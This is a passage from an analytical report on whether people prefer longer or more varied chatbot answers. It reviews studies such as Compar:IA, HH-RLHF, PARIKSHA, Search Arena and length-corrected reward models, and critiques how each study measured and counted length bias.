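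The opposite signs also complicate the result for MATTR. Both ratios were in the same regression, so the 16.8% compares answers that have the same ordinary ratio but differ in MATTR. The answer with the higher MATTR varies its words more within each stretch of 50 words, but not over the whole text. Because the two measures are related, the coefficient of each depends on whether the other is included, and MATTR might have a weaker or stronger association in a model without the ordinary ratio.

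Comparisons across chatbots can exaggerate these associations. Without the terms for individual chatbots, a one-standard-deviation advantage in MATTR in the same votes went with 32.3% higher odds of winning, about twice the adjusted figure. Much of the raw association therefore came from popular chatbots that generally use more varied vocabulary. For average sentence length, adding the terms reduced the figure from 23.7% to 2.3%.

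The vocabulary association was also stronger in longer answers. Higher MATTR was associated with a 16.5% increase in the odds among answers above the median length, but only 4.5% among shorter ones. The median was 691 tokens, while Bansal and colleagues capped their answers at 128. If the association is generally weak in short answers, that could explain why they didn't find one, and their result wouldn't conflict with the French votes.

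Users may still have been responding to something that accompanies varied vocabulary. An answer that names particular places, laws or medicines uses more different words than a vague one, and it may also be more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues partly checked for this, and found that the association fell to 13.3% when they left out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, and to 11.7% when they left out common French function words such as articles. These checks don't remove lower-case technical terms, and the regression has no measure of whether an answer was correct. The researchers also couldn't tell how many votes came from the same people, because the dataset doesn't identify users. They call variety a "stable correlate" of winning and recommend experiments that vary presentation while holding content fixed.

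*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) examined how often users had to prompt a chatbot repeatedly in conversations about finance and health. In finance, users were less likely to do so after short answers with a high MTLD than after those with a low one. This advantage shrank as answers grew longer and reversed slightly beyond about 600 words, whereas on the French site variety mattered more in long answers. But these users were not choosing between two answers, and those who prompted again may simply have wanted to know more.

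### Experiments with particular words

Experiments can come closer to showing cause and effect, but the available ones tested particular words, not variety. Replacing "subtle" with "nuanced" in an abstract, for example, doesn't change the number of different words.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether people's choices could explain why chatbots overuse certain words. They compared Meta's Llama model before and after training that included human feedback, and listed the words it used much more often afterwards. They then had Llama write many short abstracts from each set of keywords and, for 30 sets, paired an abstract containing many of the listed words with one containing few. The two kinds averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could hardly have affected the result.

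Juzek and Ward recruited participants from countries in Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%) where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of the listed words. They report this result as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 choices.

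They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported significance level comes from comparing the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could plausibly be due to chance.

Choices also depended on the specific words used. When the abstract with more of the listed words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the data, but it resembles a result from their earlier, smaller experiment in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). In that experiment, participants in India made 607 choices between abstracts with and without words that ChatGPT overuses. They showed no significant preference overall but tended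 to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had come to associate the word with AI.

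## How often do people choose the longer answer across datasets?

In most human preference datasets where this can be checked, people chose the longer answer more often, but usually by a modest margin. When both answers were ordinary, people chose the longer one between about 52% and slightly more than 60% of the time. When GPT-4 had cut one answer down to its main points, they chose the full answer 89% of the time. The exception is the Alpaca pairs from Bansal and colleagues, where people showed no visible preference for either length.

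### Putting the results on one scale

The simplest common measure is how often raters choose the longer answer, where 50% means no association with length. Converting a length slope into this percentage requires specifying how much the two answers differ in length, so two studies with different length gaps can report different percentages even if their raters have the same slope.

The longer answer's share of wins also depends on how the researcher counts ties. Suppose the longer answer wins 45 comparisons out of 100, the shorter wins 30, and raters call 25 ties. The longer answer's share is 60% if the researcher drops the ties, 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 45% if each tie counts as a loss.

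The table below includes two datasets not mentioned earlier in this report. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots in ten Indian languages, and *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems that hold spoken conversations.

| Dataset | Raters | Task | Source of pairs | Ties | Result for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca pairs (Bansal and colleagues) | Crowd workers | Mixed instructions | One model | Allowed, but discouraged | Cannot be converted; chosen and rejected answers had equal average length |
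| HH-RLHF (*Preference learning in shades of gray*) | Anthropic's raters | Conversations with an assistant | AI assistants | None in the data | Cannot be converted; chosen answers were 2.9 words longer on average |
| PARIKSHA (Watts and colleagues) | Three native speakers per pair | Questions on health, finance and culture | 30 models | Allowed | Slightly above 60% for gaps of 40 to 100 words (approximate) |
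| MTalk-Bench (Du and colleagues) | Crowd workers and volunteers | Spoken dialogue | Ten models and human speakers | Not allowed | 56.5%, with length measured in seconds |
| Compar:IA (Zilinskas and colleagues) | Visitors to a public site | Users' own prompts | 116 chatbots | Left out | 52.0% for one standard deviation of extra length, with chatbot and style held fixed |
| AlpacaEval answers (Hu and colleagues) | Study participants | General instructions | GPT-4 under different prompts | Unclear | 89.2% against concise answers; 61.6% for detailed answers |

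The table does not rank the raters by bias, because the length gaps between answers differ across datasets and most of the figures also include the effect of quality.

### Indian languages and spoken answers

Watts and colleagues collected 20 questions in each language, written by native speakers. Within each language, they compared every pair of models on every question and repeated about a tenth of the pairings with the answers swapped, which produced 21,690 comparisons in all. Three workers judged each comparison on a smartphone, choosing an answer or a tie and explaining the choice aloud. The majority verdict counted, and three different verdicts were recorded as a tie. The workers came from Karya, an Indian data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities, and most had never worked with chatbot answers.

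The workers slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers published the exact percentages for workers only as a graph. They report that GPT-4 chose the longer answer in about 60% of the same comparisons when the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words, and describe people's preference as slightly stronger than GPT-4's.

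A single length slope doesn't fit this pattern. A share of 60% means log-odds of about 0.41. That is a slope of 1.0 per 100 words if the longer answer has 40 extra words, but only 0.41 if it has 100. An analysis that assumes a constant slope would therefore underestimate the preference at small differences and overestimate it at large ones. Watts and colleagues capped answers at 300 words, and suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish because the models were weak in these languages.

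Bansal and colleagues could have missed a preference this strong only under the most generous estimate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies.

Differences between models are a more plausible explanation. Bansal and colleagues compared answers from a single model, while Watts and colleagues matched GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B against much weaker models. If the better models also wrote more, the longer answer would often win on quality. The researchers noticed from some of the workers' choices that people liked friendly, well-formatted answers with colloquial language and examples. Examples make answers longer, so some of the preference for length may have been a preference for useful content.

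In the spoken comparisons, Du and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two recordings according to a stated ability, such as reasoning or recognising emotion. After quality checks, they kept 1,602 of 1,912 comparisons. People chose the longer recording 56.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.6% to 59.3%). The paper also reports this as a "length bias" of 12.9 percentage points, the share for the longer recording minus the share for the shorter one.

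Du and colleagues report that chosen recordings were 4.7 seconds longer than rejected ones. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 12 words, compared with a difference of zero words in the Alpaca pairs and three in HH-RLHF. But a recording can be longer because the speech is slower or has more pauses, so duration is only a rough measure of word count.

The researchers mostly paired systems with similar ratings, which limits the effect of differences in ability but doesn't remove it. They also found that systems with extremely short answers performed badly, while length beyond a certain minimum brought little benefit. The 56.5% may therefore come partly from people rejecting answers that were too short to be useful.

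### A small average gap in HH-RLHF

*Preference learning in shades of gray* describes the length bias in HH-RLHF as consistent but modest. The median length is 739 characters for chosen answers and 716 for rejected ones. The difference in length is close to zero for most pairs and much larger for a few, in both directions.

Different slopes can produce the same average gap of 2.87 words. The approximation gap ≈ b·s²/2 gives a slope of b ≈ 2·gap/s², where s is the standard deviation of the length differences. If s is 40 words, the slope is 0.36 per 100 words, and raters choose an answer with 100 extra words 59% of the time. If s is 80 words, the slope is 0.09 per 100 words, and they choose the same answer 52% of the time. To calculate how often raters choose the longer answer, a researcher would need the individual length differences or their spread, as well as the average.

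The same work tested whether length helps a reward model predict people's choices. Giving the best model the length as well as the text raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 78%, and adding all four extra features, which also included refusals and similarity to the prompt, raised it to 83%. Length therefore helps predict these choices, but less than toxicity does. Saito and colleagues used the same dataset when they found that people tended to choose the longer version, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

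### How style control works

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, rank chatbots by the votes of their users. If users reward length, a chatbot can climb the ranking by writing more. In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced a correction called style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry model:

1. Give each chatbot a strength, θ. Without a correction for style, the difference in strength alone determines the predicted vote: logit P(A chosen) = θ_A − θ_B.
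2. For each vote, measure how the two answers differ in length and formatting, such as the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. The difference in length is relative: (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 300 and 200 words differ by 0.2, and so do answers of 30 and 20 words.
3. Add a term for each difference in style, so that the model becomes logit P(A chosen) = θ_A − θ_B + β₁·(length difference) + β₂·(list difference) + …
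4. Estimate all the strengths and style coefficients together, by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable.
5. Rank the chatbots by θ, which now predicts how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The length coefficient depends mainly on how results vary with answer length when the same two chatbots are compared. Suppose chatbot A usually writes 50% more than chatbot B, but the difference varies from prompt to prompt. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, this raises the length coefficient. A's average success mostly affects its estimated strength instead.

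If the length difference between two chatbots never varied, the model could not separate the effect of length from the difference in the chatbots' strength. If A always writes 300 words, B always writes 200, and A wins 60% of the time, the log-odds of 0.41 must equal θ_A − θ_B + 0.2·β₁, where θ is a chatbot's strength and β₁ is the length coefficient. A coefficient of zero would make A stronger by 0.41, while a coefficient of 2 would make the two almost equal, and both fit the votes perfectly. Real leaderboards contain many chatbots whose answers vary in length, which makes the problem less severe, but their coefficients still depend on assumptions about how length affects votes across matchups.

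Style control also cannot separate useful length from padding. A chatbot that is strong in a subject may write an answer that is both longer and better, but its strength θ is only an average over all subjects, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of the better content. This is the b + c·d problem again, except that d now describes how quality changes with length within matchups instead of across the whole dataset. If stronger chatbots win votes by including useful detail, the correction can lower their scores too much.

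### The French votes under a similar correction

Zilinskas and colleagues used the same approach for the French votes. They found that the odds of an answer being chosen rose by 8.3% per standard deviation of length, which is a coefficient of 0.08. The median answer had 691 tokens, so a standard deviation could easily be hundreds of words. If it were 300 words, the slope would be less than 0.03 per 100 words, far below the 0.2 used as a modest preference in earlier examples.

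This figure may understate the length association because the regression also included the type-token ratio, which normally falls with length. Answers with a lower ratio won more often, so the ratio's coefficient may include part of the effect of length. The figure estimates how often the longer answer wins when its type-token ratio and other features match those of the other answer, a condition that longer answers rarely meet in everyday use.

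Conditions on the site could also have affected the preference. *compar:IA* describes users as unpaid volunteers who can write any prompt and need no account. About a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education. After each vote, users see an estimate of the energy used to generate the answers, which depends partly on the number of tokens. Regular visitors may have learned to associate long answers with higher energy use, although no one has tested whether this changed their votes.

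### People's verdicts on concise and detailed answers

AlpacaEval normally uses GPT-4 as the judge, but Hu and colleagues added human judgments. They divided the material into eight parts and gave each part to five participants, who saw two answers side by side in random positions.

GPT-4 had written all the answers. Its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, served as the opponents. The researchers then asked it for concise answers containing only the most crucial points, for detailed answers covering every relevant aspect, and for answers under a "quality enhancement" prompt that requested detail, relevance and logic. The table shows how often each type won:

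| GPT-4's answers | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 as judge, corrected for length | People, with opponents of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People rejected the concise answers far more strongly than they favoured the detailed ones. This may be because an ordinary answer already covered what most people wanted to know, so shortening it removed more value than lengthening it added. This difference also means that no single figure can describe a preference for length, even for the same participants and instructions.

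For the last column, Hu and colleagues grouped answers into 200-word bands by length and chose each answer's opponent from the same band. The win rate for each type of answer moved about halfway back to 50%. For example, detailed answers beat chance by 11.6 percentage points against ordinary opponents and by 6.0 points against opponents of similar length. About half of people's preference therefore depended on the difference in length, though the longer opponents may also have contained more useful information.

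The length bands are also wide. The answers paired with those below 200 words averaged 146 words, so a concise answer of 60 words could still be compared with a much longer one. Some of the remaining preference against concise answers may therefore be due to length.

The length-corrected column uses AlpacaEval's counterpart to style control, which fits a regression to the AI judge's choices and removes the length term before calculating the win rate. This estimates which answer would win if both were the same length. Hu and colleagues consider the correction unreliable because its results differ greatly from people's ordinary choices, especially for concise answers, but those people judged answers of unequal length. The last column is a fairer comparison, and there the correction is closer to people's choices for all three types of answer. It still undervalues the quality-enhanced answers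 by 9.5 points, as one would expect if it removed some useful content along with length.

### Fourteen datasets, but not fourteen human results

An earlier version of the work by Hu and colleagues reports that chosen answers were longer than rejected ones in 14 preference datasets, and attributes this to human labelling. The list of datasets does not support such a general claim, because several contain preferences or chosen answers that came from AI:

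- The HH-RLHF entry is a modified version in which GPT-4's answers replaced the ones people had chosen. The length of its chosen answers therefore depends on how GPT-4 writes.
- GPT-4 supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback, and the Argilla entry is a refined version of the same dataset.
- A reward model scored the answers in a dataset built from a small Pythia model.
- The full name of the ElixLatent dataset includes "preferences_gpt4", which suggests that GPT-4 supplied its preferences.

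Another dataset, HC3, pairs answers by human experts with answers by ChatGPT. Without a record of which answers people preferred, treating one group as "chosen" would show only which kind of writer gives longer answers.

Some of the 14 datasets contain human preferences, including Stanford's collection from Reddit, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and a set of Chatbot Arena votes. The finding may well be true of these. But other datasets combine several existing ones, so the same preferences could appear more than once, and 14 is too high a count of the times researchers have independently found the pattern in people.

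Developers train reward models on mixtures like these. Hu and colleagues used ten reward models to score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. When a reward model is trained on both human and AI preferences, we can't tell from these scores which of the two led it to score detailed answers higher.

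In the version they published in November 2025, Hu and colleagues focus on AI judges and offer a different explanation. They split quality into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information an answer contains given the instruction.

Conditional entropy does not measure usefulness. Answers full of unrelated detail had about the same information mass as the ordinary answers they lost to. The researchers treat irrelevance as a lack of desirability, so the split between desirability and information mass can accommodate both a preference for useful detail and a dislike of padding. But it can't predict which reaction a longer answer will trigger unless someone judges whether the extra content is relevant. They tested the split mainly with AI judges. The human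 verdicts on concise and detailed answers are consistent with it, but do not measure desirability and information mass separately.

### People and AI judges on the same pairs

Studies disagree on whether people or AI judges favour longer answers more. A fair comparison requires both to judge the same pairs, because the link between length and preference can vary across sets of answers even if the judges are equally biased.

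In the Indian-language study, people favoured the longer answer slightly more than GPT-4 did. Both judged all the pairs under similar instructions, but people called more ties. Watts and colleagues found that when people thought both answers contained false claims, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases and people in 53%. If ties count as half a win, people's extra ties pull their share towards 50% and understate their preference. If the researchers left ties out, people's share covers fewer pairs than GPT-4's, and the answers in those pairs may differ more in quality. The small difference between people and GPT-4 could therefore depend on how the researchers counted ties.

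On the AlpacaEval answers, whether people or GPT-4 chose the longer answer more often depended on the pair. People chose the ordinary answer over the concise one 89.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4. They chose the detailed answer over the ordinary one 61.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4.

An example from Hu and colleagues shows how the second difference can arise. The instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as the judge preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The extra discussion apparently had little value to people, since the question needed only a brief verdict. When the researchers replaced the short answer with one similar in length to the long answer, GPT-4 and people made the same choice.

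Whether an AI judge favours longer answers more than people do depends on the model. In the *PRIMEAPE* test, GPT-4o-mini favoured them more than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. Saito and colleagues also had people and AI judge the same pairs, but their measure of verbosity bias can't show which favours longer answers more.

Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges have a stronger length bias than people, and give figures of 17.3 points for AI and 12.9 for people. The 17.3 belongs to only one of their three AI judges:

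| Judge | Chose the longer recording | 95% confidence interval | Longer share minus shorter share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | 17.3 points |

Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer recording 2.1 percentage points more often than people did. If the two samples are independent, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer recording 4.5 points less often than people did, which is outside the margin of error, so the clearest difference in the table goes against the researchers' conclusion. People and AI judges made different numbers of comparisons, so they cannot all have judged the same pairs, and some of the differences may come from the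 recordings each judge received.

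## Does the kind of task explain the differences?

The kind of task probably explains part of the variation between datasets. On one comparison site, the association between length and preference was about half as strong for factual lookups as for all prompts together, though still positive. It is unclear whether raters are more biased in some tasks or extra words are more useful there.

### Two ways in which a task could matter

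Extra words improve an answer more often when someone asks why a treaty failed, which may take several paragraphs to explain, than when someone asks for the treaty's year, which takes one number. A researcher who looks only at lengths estimates a slope of about b + c·d, where d is how much quality rises with each additional 100 words. The estimated slope will therefore differ between tasks if d does, even among raters with no length bias (b = 0).

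A separate claim is that b itself differs between tasks. Raters might ignore padding when the answer is a date they can quickly check, but mistake it for thoroughness when they don't know the subject.

Lengths and choices alone cannot separate these claims. Suppose that c = 0.5 and that a researcher estimates a slope of 0.2 per 100 words for factual questions and 0.6 for explanations. Two quite different accounts fit these estimates:

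| | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Only usefulness varies | b = 0.2, d = 0 | b = 0.2, d = 0.8 |
| Only the bias varies | b = 0, d = 0.4 | b = 0.4, d = 0.4 |

To test whether the usefulness of length or the raters' bias towards it varies between tasks, a researcher could add 100 words of harmless padding to answers from both tasks and ask the same raters to compare each padded answer with its original. If only the usefulness of length varies, raters should prefer the padded answer about 55% of the time in both tasks. If only the bias varies, they should prefer it 50% of the time for factual questions and 60% for explanations. Yang and colleagues manipulated length, but only in legal documents.

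Most of the available studies record choices between ordinary answers instead. The most informative ones cover several tasks with one site and one method.

### Factual lookups and open-ended requests

The clearest comparison of this kind is in *Search Arena*, a study of chatbots that search the web before they answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,650 votes in seven weeks from visitors to a section of the Chatbot Arena site. GPT-4.1 sorted the prompts by what the user wanted, and its labels agreed well with people's. Factual lookups made up 19.3% of prompts. Answers to them averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing.

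The researchers added length to a Bradley–Terry model, as in style control. The length coefficient was 0.334 for all prompts and 0.156 for factual lookups. If two chatbots were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would get 58% of the votes overall and 54% on factual lookups. The coefficient for all prompts includes the factual lookups, so the coefficient for the remaining prompts is probably nearer 0.38.

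Part of this difference could come from how the researchers measured length. If they used the relative length difference from style control, a value of 0.2 would mean a gap of about 67 words between typical factual answers but 169 words between typical creative ones. The coefficient would then be smaller for factual lookups even if users responded equally to each extra word in both tasks.

The French votes make this explanation less likely. Zilinskas and colleagues split them by answer length and found that an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one that was a standard deviation longer would win 59% of the time in the first group and 52% in the second. Extra length therefore seems to matter more when answers are short, yet it mattered less for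 factual lookups, which have short answers. This suggests that the task itself explains the difference, although the two sites differ in many other ways.

There is little direct evidence on length in coding tasks. The French analysis broke down only formatting by task, using rough keyword rules to classify the prompts. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in coding tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, but the association across all tasks was close to zero. An overall figure for length could hide similar differences between tasks.

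Neither site assigned people to tasks. Users wrote their own prompts, so those who look up facts may differ from those who request an analysis. For example, users in a hurry may ask more factual questions and also have less patience for long answers.

The search votes also suggest that useful content may not explain the whole association. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Users apparently rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). They may treat extra sentences the same way, though a citation is a different signal from length.

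*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) also found that the length association changes with the prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. This association grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics.

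Both increases could occur because longer answers are more useful in these cases. A long prompt often contains several requests, and a fair answer on a controversial topic may need to cover several positions. But raters may also find such answers harder to check, and so rely more on length. Without a separate measure of how useful the extra words were, the ratings are consistent with either explanation.

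In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one group rated responses as text and another rated the same responses as audio. Both groups gave longer responses higher ratings, with a coefficient of 4.92 for text and 3.52 for audio. Differences in content cannot explain this gap, because the words were the same. Still, length may be less useful to a listener, who can't skim. The groups also consisted of different people, and the estimated difference of 1.53 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 3.02, so it could be close to zero.

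These results partly support Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that they found no preference, while Saito and colleagues did, because the tasks differed. Saito and colleagues used creative prompts for GPT-4. The Alpaca study could have missed a modest association, and a weaker one would be even easier to miss. But the length coefficient was positive even for factual lookups, so a broad mix of instructions should weaken the association without removing it.

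### Summaries, explanations and clinical advice

Summaries are a useful test because brevity is part of the task. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries the posters had written themselves. The models had learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers used a regression to estimate how often people would prefer the models' summaries if both were the same length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the models' summaries by about 5%, but people would still have chosen the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

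Length therefore explained only a small part of that model's advantage, and some of that part may have arisen because longer summaries covered more of the post.

Long-form questions are at the other extreme. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) gathered 1.3 million comparisons of answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. They excluded questions with a one-fact answer, requests for personal advice, and requests only for code. On a sample of about 5,000 comparisons, they tested how well nine qualities predicted people's choices. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Conciseness had a positive weight (0.17), which suggests that people wanted a full answer without unnecessary words. However, a language model scored completeness, and it may have given answers higher scores just for being longer.

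The researchers also examined pairs where an AI judge disagreed with people. GPT-4o disagreed on 419 pairs. In 248 of these, people chose the shorter answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one, while in the other 171 it was the other way round. Overall, GPT-4o therefore chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did. Its accuracy of 69.4% implies a total of about 1,370 pairs, so the difference is 5.6 percentage points. For Llama-4, the difference was only 2.4 points and could be due to chance.

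People thus often preferred a concise answer even when the question called for detail. But many of them never compared two answers side by side. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange data, in which a comment is labelled as preferred if it was posted later than another and still received a higher score. Such scores also depend on who saw each comment and when.

Clinical advice raises a different problem, because extra content can be wrong or dangerous. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, more than 730 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Winning answers were longer than losing ones, yet longer answers scored negatively for accuracy 49.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones. For harmlessness, the figures were 49.7% and 22.6%.

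Length may not have caused these failures. Answers to longer case descriptions also had more failures, and a difficult case may lead a model to write more. The clinicians also rarely chose against their own safety ratings. In about 5,160 comparisons with the necessary scores, they rated the chosen answer as less accurate than the rejected one 2.1% of the time, and as less harmless 4.0% of the time. They rated the chosen answer as more accurate in 61% of these comparisons.

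The researchers classify length, clarity and completeness as "surface" features and report that these predict choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness do (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher is better). In medicine, though, completeness can affect safety, for example when an answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. The two sets of features also overlap, since a model using all of them reaches only 0.731. The analysis does not separate length from clarity and completeness, so it cannot show how much clinicians reward length by itself.

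Daynauth and Mars (2024), in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, studied several tasks with one procedure, but the tasks were very similar. The paper mentions five use cases and describes four, all short messages in a productivity app called Myca:

- encouragement after a user creates a first task
- praise for completing the day's tasks
- a daily pep talk
- a suggestion for organising tasks

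Daynauth and Mars report that people comparing messages from small language models favoured models with longer output, but they don't give the size of this preference for each of the four use cases. They show that a correction brought an AI judge's ranking of the models closer to the human ranking in all four. In the suggestions use case, the rank correlation rose from −27 to 45, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

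This improvement is weak evidence about length. The correction multiplies each model's score by its human win rate and divides the result by how often the model's output was longer. Including the human win rate would tend to bring the rankings closer together even if length had no effect on anyone's choices.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

If the right length depends on the task, a reward model should give length more weight for some prompts than for others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built such a model. It calculates three quantities and combines them:

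reward = quality score + (prompt weight × length score)

The researchers train the length score to rise with the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. The prompt weight depends only on the user's request, so the model can learn to reward length more when someone wants a full explanation than when someone asks a narrow question.

They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary reward model and two existing corrections, Bal and Odin. Bal balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Odin learns separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. They trained all four models on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-domain questions.

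| | Accuracy in predicting people's choices | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive model | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Removing length lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points and more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral", and describe them as different kinds of query. But they sorted the pairs by which answer people chose, without looking at the prompt. The same prompt could therefore appear in both groups if people chose the longer answer in one pair and the shorter in another.

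This way of sorting makes some of the result unavoidable. A model that always chose the longer answer would make no errors in the first group and only errors in the second. Any correction that makes a model choose the longer answer less often will tend to increase errors in the first group and reduce them in the second, even if every prompt calls for the same length.

The error rates are more useful for estimating how often each model chose the longer answer. The ordinary model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in the two groups, weighted by their size, so these three figures imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. The ordinary model chose it in about 74%, Bal and Odin in about 48%, and the adaptive model in about 60%. Ordinary training therefore exaggerated people's tendency to choose the longer answer, Bal and Odin removed it, and the adaptive model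 nearly matched it.

The adaptive model's advantage in accuracy is less certain. It beat the ordinary model by one point on WebGPT but was less accurate in three of the paper's five tests, including two that started from other language models. It may also have matched the overall human rate without identifying which prompts called for length.

### What the loss of accuracy means

The cost of removing length varied greatly when Bu and colleagues tested the same reward models on other datasets:

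| Test data | Ordinary model | Bal | Odin | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic's assistant conversations | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |

Bal and Odin lost more than 6 points on technical questions but almost nothing on conversations, perhaps because technical answers need more room for code and explanation. However, the datasets also had different raters. The corrections also removed less of the length bias on conversations, where both models' scores still rose with length, so the small loss there may mean only that the models were still using length.

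The lost accuracy does not measure the share of the length association that reflects real preference, because accuracy here means agreement with people's choices, including any biased ones. If raters saw 100 pairs of equally good answers and chose the longer one 60 times, purely because it was longer, a reward model that used length could predict 60 choices correctly, while one that ignored length could expect to predict only 50. Accuracy would fall by the same 10 points if the longer answer were better in 60 pairs and worse in 40, raters always chose the better one, and the model had no information except length. In that case, the preference for longer answers would be entirely a response to quality.

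The loss does show that length helped the models predict choices. Always picking the longer WebGPT answer would have been right about 59% of the time, about as often as Bal and slightly more often than Odin. But that rule would work equally well whether people wanted the extra content or simply liked long answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem is more general. No score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction removes a bias, overcorrects it, or shifts it to another feature, such as a confident tone. This holds even if the researcher knows the true quality of every test answer, because a language model trained with the corrected reward will write answers that differ from those in the test set. They examined 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out overcorrection or a shifted bias.

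They recommend checking the answers that a language model produces under the corrected reward. Bu and colleagues did part of this by training a language model with each reward model and asking GPT-4o to compare the answers. The model trained with Bal wrote answers less than half as long as those of the model trained with the ordinary reward model, and it won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. The model trained with the adaptive version wrote slightly shorter answers than the ordinary one, and it won 37% and lost 28%. But GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, so these results aren't an independent measure of quality.

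Factual accuracy is a better test because it does not depend on a rater's taste. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the length penalty lowered accuracy on open factual questions but did not change it on multiple-choice questions. The penalty also made the model express more confidence in its answers. In that experiment at least, penalising length removed something useful, even on questions that might seem to need only a short answer.

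## Does the way response pairs are built explain the differences?

The way researchers build response pairs explains much of the conflict, because it can hide, enlarge or reverse a length preference. Lawyers stopped favouring the better of two legal documents after a model regenerated the weaker one at greater length. In another experiment, researchers used a model to lengthen short answers while trying to change nothing else, and people mostly chose the shorter version. Pairs of short answers from a single model, such as the Alpaca pairs, may differ too little in length to reveal a modest preference.

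### Five kinds of pair

Take the question about the wine stain again. A researcher could sample two answers from one model, or one answer from each of two models. She could also add padding to an answer, have a model rewrite it at a different length, or look for two answers that are equally long. People's choices tell her something different in each case:

| Kind of pair | Why the lengths differ | What the choices can reveal |
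|---|---|---|
| Two answers from one model | Chance | The length association, without differences in ability between models |
| Answers from different models | Mostly the models' habits | The length association, mixed with differences in ability |
| Padded answer and original | The researcher adds empty text | The effect of padding |
| Rewritten answer and original | Someone lengthens or shortens an answer | The effect of useful length, padding or both, depending on the new text |
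| Two answers of equal length | They do not | What people prefer when length cannot help |

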